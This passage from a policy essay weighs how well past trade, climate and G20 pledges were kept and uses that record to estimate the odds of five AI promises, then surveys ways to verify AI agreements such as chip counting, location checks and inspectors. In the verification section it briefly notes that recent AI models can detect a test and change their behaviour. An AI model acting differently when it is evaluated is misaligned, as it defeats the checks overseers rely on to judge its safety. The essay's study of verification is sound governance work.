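Of these three trade pledges, the two with precise terms were kept less well than the vague one. Phase One had annual dollar targets, a deadline and legal force, but China made none of the additional purchases it had promised. The EU's energy pledge also has an amount and an end date, and European buyers are far behind the pace it requires. Japan only welcomed the American chip industry's expectation that foreign chipmakers would get 20 percent of its market, in a secret letter that the two governments read differently, yet foreign chipmakers reached that share. Rapson and Kirton also found lower compliance with G20 promises that stated a date or a sum of money.

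Exact figures probably don't cause promises to fail. Leaders tend to put large numbers on the promises they most want people to notice, and large numbers are hard to reach and easy to check. The soybean pledges also had exact figures, but for modest amounts, and they did fairly well. Firm wording may help a little. Rapson and Kirton think binding language and ministerial meetings are the features most likely to have caused higher compliance. But Phase One failed despite being legally binding, because its targets were too high.

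Matching texts from both governments don't predict delivery either. China fell short on Phase One, which both governments signed, but bought the soybeans, for which only Washington published figures. Matching texts do settle whether there was a promise at all. In May 2026 the White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, Chinese statements affirmed neither point, so it will be hard to accuse China of breaking its word if North Korea keeps its weapons.

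### What did go with delivery

The best single predictor of whether a promise is kept is how little it requires. China is close to its undemanding soybean target for 2026 and far behind on the more ambitious $17 billion pledge. Several eastern European countries met their Copenhagen targets largely because their old industries had already collapsed. There are exceptions. Japan's chip target and the climate finance goal each required roughly a doubling, and both were met, though late, while some companies missed unambitious climate targets. Low ambition amounts to the selection effect, so although it helps forecast whether a promise will be kept, an unambitious promise has probably changed very little.

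The next factor is whether the government directly controls the promised act. Beijing can order state-owned firms to buy soybeans at a loss, whereas the European Commission cannot order a refinery to buy American oil. Control removes a government's best excuse for failing, but the government still needs a reason to keep its promise. The Saudi government was the only buyer of the weapons it promised to buy, and it still fell far short. Beijing could have approved orders for Boeing aircraft under Phase One and apparently chose not to.

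Leverage can supply that reason if it falls on whoever has to act. In 1987 the United States put tariffs on exports from the same Japanese electronics companies that were supposed to buy foreign chips. The tariff threat against Europe worried carmakers and the Commission, but it didn't target the utilities and refiners that buy the fuel. There also has to be some leverage left to enforce the promise, and by 2020 the United States had little left to enforce Phase One. The buyer can use leverage too, as Beijing is doing now by holding back farm purchases until Washington cuts tariffs.

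Japan's ministry had leverage behind it but no legal control over buyers, while Saudi Arabia had control but no apparent leverage on it. Japan did much better. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that leverage can make up for missing control more easily than control can make up for missing leverage.

Outside measurement is the weakest of the four on its own. Economists tracked China's Phase One purchases every month, and China still fell short. Measurement seems to matter mainly because leverage depends on it. Washington could threaten Japan in 1992 because both governments were measuring the foreign share every quarter. Nobody was tracking companies' climate targets, and when nearly a third of the companies that had them stopped reporting on them, almost no one noticed. Wang and colleagues call the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw in the 2023 White House commitments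 on AI.

A change of government can undo all four. The United States did far worse on the G20 promises Trump inherited from Biden than on the G7 promises his own government made. This has already happened to an AI promise. The channel for AI talks that American and Chinese officials opened in Geneva in 2024 did not survive the transition in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Any American promise due after January 2029 carries this risk.

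### Twenty-nine, 57 or 62 percent

A forecaster who starts from the record of past promises has to pick a reference class, and the choice can double the starting estimate.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Who judged | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 45 US–Japan trade agreements (13 rated successful) | Companies that stood to gain | Major agreements since 1980 |
| 57% | Dollars promised in one agreement, Phase One | Economists, from trade data | A single case |
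| 62% | G7 members' scores, counting only full compliance | University analysts | Partly for being possible within a year |

The three figures average 49 percent, but that average is not meaningful because the first figure counts agreements, the second dollars and the third scores. If a G7 country spent 57 percent of the money it had promised, analysts would probably give it a 0, for partial compliance, which would add nothing to the 62 percent. Likewise, Phase One would count as a failure on the American Chamber of Commerce's list, even though China bought more than half of what it had promised.

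The figures also depend on how success is counted within each class. Including the Chamber's "marginal successes" more than doubles the Chamber's figure, and measuring China's purchases as an increase over 2017 makes China's figure negative.

Which figure to use depends on the question. For a government's promise to do something definite within a year, 62 percent for the G7 or 54 percent for the G20 is a reasonable starting estimate. For whether a deal will please the people it was meant to help, the Chamber's 29 percent is a closer guide. Four pledges of large purchases or payments in the first table have passed a stated deadline: Japan's chips, Phase One, the 12 million tons of soybeans and climate finance. None reached its figure on time, but three reached it within about two years, by at least one published count. The deadline of such a pledge therefore deserves more doubt than the amount.

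### Five AI promises on the same columns

The ranges in the last column below are judgements, based on the nearest reference class and adjusted for the four predictors. A reader who weighs the predictors differently could reasonably shift the ranges by ten points or more.

| Promise | Ambition against the baseline | Who has to act | Same text from both sides? | Who can measure | Leverage | Likelihood (judgement) |
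|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Low | The company | One text for all signatories | Anyone | Publicity, and law in California | 65–85% |
| Halt a dangerous model | Very high | The company, which also sets the threshold | Same text at Seoul, different policies since | The company and reviewers it admits | Very little | 5–20% |
| Open a US–China incident channel | Low | Two governments | Almost | The two governments | The truce, weakly | 60–80% to open, 10–30% to carry an embarrassing report |
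| Keep humans in military decisions | Almost none on a loose reading | Two armed forces | No, only Washington described it | The armed forces themselves | Fear of a rival's response | 90–95% on a loose reading, 15–30% for a matching text |
| EU: buy $40 billion of AI chips | Low if all buyers count, high if only public centres do | Cloud companies or public centres | Yes | Nobody yet | Tariff threat, weakly | 80–95% or under 10%, depending on who counts |

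*Publishing a safety framework.* The range is the chance that a company building frontier models, having newly promised a framework, publishes one within a year of the deadline. Of the 13 original Seoul signatories that had no framework when they signed, seven published one within ten months of the deadline. Excluding Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, which had some excuse, the rate is seven of 11, or 64 percent. California's law raises the estimate for any large developer it covers. The estimate is no higher because Mistral and Zhipu kept competing and published nothing.

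*Halting a dangerous model.* This range covers the case in which a company's model crosses the danger threshold in its own policy without adequate safeguards, and the company holds it back for at least six months while a rival releases a comparable one. The company has complete control over whether to hold the model back, which ought to help, but it also controls the threshold. By July 2026, four leading companies had weakened their promises to pause, most of them before they had much reason to invoke them. The lower end of the range is above zero because regulators in Brussels can order a model off the European market. A promise to delay a model for a few weeks to repair a safeguard is much easier to keep and should be given far better odds.

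*Opening an incident channel.* The two governments' texts from September are almost identical, a phone line costs little, and the 2015 hotline on cybercrime opened within 11 months. The first range is for a working line by the end of September 2027. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The AI channel meets the last condition well, but it has no published schedule or definition of an incident, and it depends on a truce that the two presidents extended only briefly.

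The lower range is for the most important use, when a government warns its rival about an incident that the rival has not yet discovered and that makes the sender look bad. Governments have strong reasons to stay quiet then. They have better reasons to call when a runaway system is already inside the other country's networks, because the victim will find out anyway.

The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is nearly sure to hold if "involved" means only that commanders still make the major decisions, which they almost certainly will in both armed forces at the end of 2028. The 90 to 95 percent estimate is therefore very little evidence of safety. No text supports a stricter reading, in which a person approves every target, and outsiders could not verify whether that version had been kept. The more useful question is whether both governments will publish the same sentence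 on the subject by the end of 2027, as they did on nuclear weapons in 2024. Xinhua reported from Shenzhen that the two sides had agreed to map out an action plan for the relationship, which could include such a sentence.

Europe's pledge to buy $40 billion of chips has no deadline, so the ranges assume the end of 2028. Whether Europe keeps it depends largely on which purchases count. If purchases by American cloud companies for their European data centres count, Europe will very probably pass $40 billion because it wants the computing power. If only publicly funded centres count, even building all five planned gigafactories would leave it well short.

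### Why restraint is harder than buying

A serious objection to using purchase pledges as evidence about AI commitments is that a broken purchase pledge can be easier to detect and make up for. When China buys too few soybeans, American farmers lose sales, but weekly figures show the shortfall and China can make it up the next year. When a country secretly keeps training a model it promised to pause, it gains on its rival, which may not find out for months, and the loss may be impossible to make up. The rival may end up worse off than if there had been no pause.

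Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give this as the reason states may refuse to limit their own AI development without a way to check on others. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concludes that if no one had the technical means to enforce a signed limit on training, reputation would be the main reason to comply. He adds that reputation is worth most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. That uncertainty weakens the comparison with trade pledges. Japan and China kept parts of their promises because they expected to need the American market for years, whereas a government that believed it was months from a decisive lead in AI might care little about its reputation with customers.

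*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leading country and a follower six months behind it stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. Each gains from the pause, because the risk of catastrophe falls and neither loses ground to the other. Each would gain more by restarting in secret, unless the other caught it in time to respond. The agreement therefore holds only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

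That condition gets harder to meet as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. That is longer than its six-month lag suggests, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. By month 24, it would need only 5.7 months. This leaves the other side less time to react, so it has to monitor more closely, which costs more. With Gan's numbers, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

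The estimates in months depend on assumed values for what each country stands to gain or lose, so they are not a sound basis for planning. The direction of the result is more robust. It also weakens the case for proposals such as Plan A, a scenario from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would have to last about three times as long as the one in Gan's basic example, and racing by both sides would remain a stable outcome throughout.

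The objection lowers the estimates for promises of restraint but barely changes the others, because failing to publish a document, open a phone line or buy chips doesn't help anyone win a race. If halting a dangerous model were an ordinary corporate target, its estimate would start near 61 percent, the share of companies that reported meeting their climate targets. The race is the main reason the top of the estimated range is 20 percent.

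Hidden breaches also make the record look too good. If governments or companies promise restraint on AI and nobody can see inside their data centres, years may pass without a proven violation. Better concealment may also have made China's record on hacking after 2015 look better than it was. A clean record on AI restraint would deserve little weight unless somebody had been able to detect breaches.

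A pause between two AI powers might be easier to keep than a trade purchase pledge. Gan points to older research finding that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they share a large stake. A pause would meet both conditions, whereas no purchase pledge protects anyone from catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals even though each had strong reasons to cheat. But those agreements rested on terms that each side could check, so they are better evidence for what a verified AI agreement could do than for trusting an unverified one.

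### Which promises could become checkable

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm that a country used its declared chips as it said and that it has no large undeclared stock. The paper describes six fairly independent ways to do this. Three rely on technology: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. States could start using the human methods with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. States determined to cheat could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

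The most practical way to start verifying AI commitments is to count chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. They would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking a chip's location remotely by having trusted servers time its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. These checks are designed for American export controls, but the paper suggests that they could later support international agreements.

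The EU's chip pledge is the easiest of the five to make checkable with these tools. Nobody gains much by cheating on it, and both governments already want to know where the chips are. They would still have to agree on who counts as a buyer and convert chip counts into dollar values.

A promise to hold back dangerous models is much harder to check, first because inspectors can't confirm that a model is safe. The science of testing models is still young, and Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Inspectors can in principle confirm that nobody has run a training job above a certain size, so governments would have to use a limit on computing power as a substitute for the promise they care about. Baker and colleagues caution that whether such a limit achieves its purpose is a separate question from whether anyone can verify it.

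Even the limit on computing power needs equipment that doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters are available now. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count their calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, they would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest and possibly not until 2034. Governments that want a verified pause before then will have to rely on inspectors and informants.

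Counting chips would miss some research entirely. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them on less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. Scaling up a technique takes far more, so a country could hide the invention more easily than the finished model. Scher's list of 28 ways to check on research therefore relies heavily on people. He suggests rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and permanent auditors like the inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant. He also suggests short-notice inspections, which the chemical weapons treaty already allows, though no country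 has ever demanded one.

Companies could accept outside auditors now, without a treaty. An AI developer could make its promise to halt partly checkable by writing its threshold as a number, giving an outside evaluator permanent access and the authority to decide when a model has crossed the threshold, and giving up the right to veto what the evaluator publishes. The developer would lose some secrecy and most of its freedom to reinterpret the threshold, which is presumably why no company has gone that far.

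The incident channel needs no new technology. The two governments could announce the date it opened, name the offices at each end, hold test calls on a fixed schedule and publish what counts as an incident. Godek and Elmgren suggest a standing dialogue that draws on the arrangement the two militaries use to discuss safety at sea. The announcements and test calls would show outsiders that the line worked, but only the governments would know whether they were using it honestly. Each could check the other by comparing the alerts it received with the incidents it discovered itself.

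Verification research helps least with the promise to keep weapons under human control. Under the 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to show that AI lacks a physical measurement that experts on both sides can repeat and accept. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't can differ only in their software, which the owner could change the day after the inspectors left.
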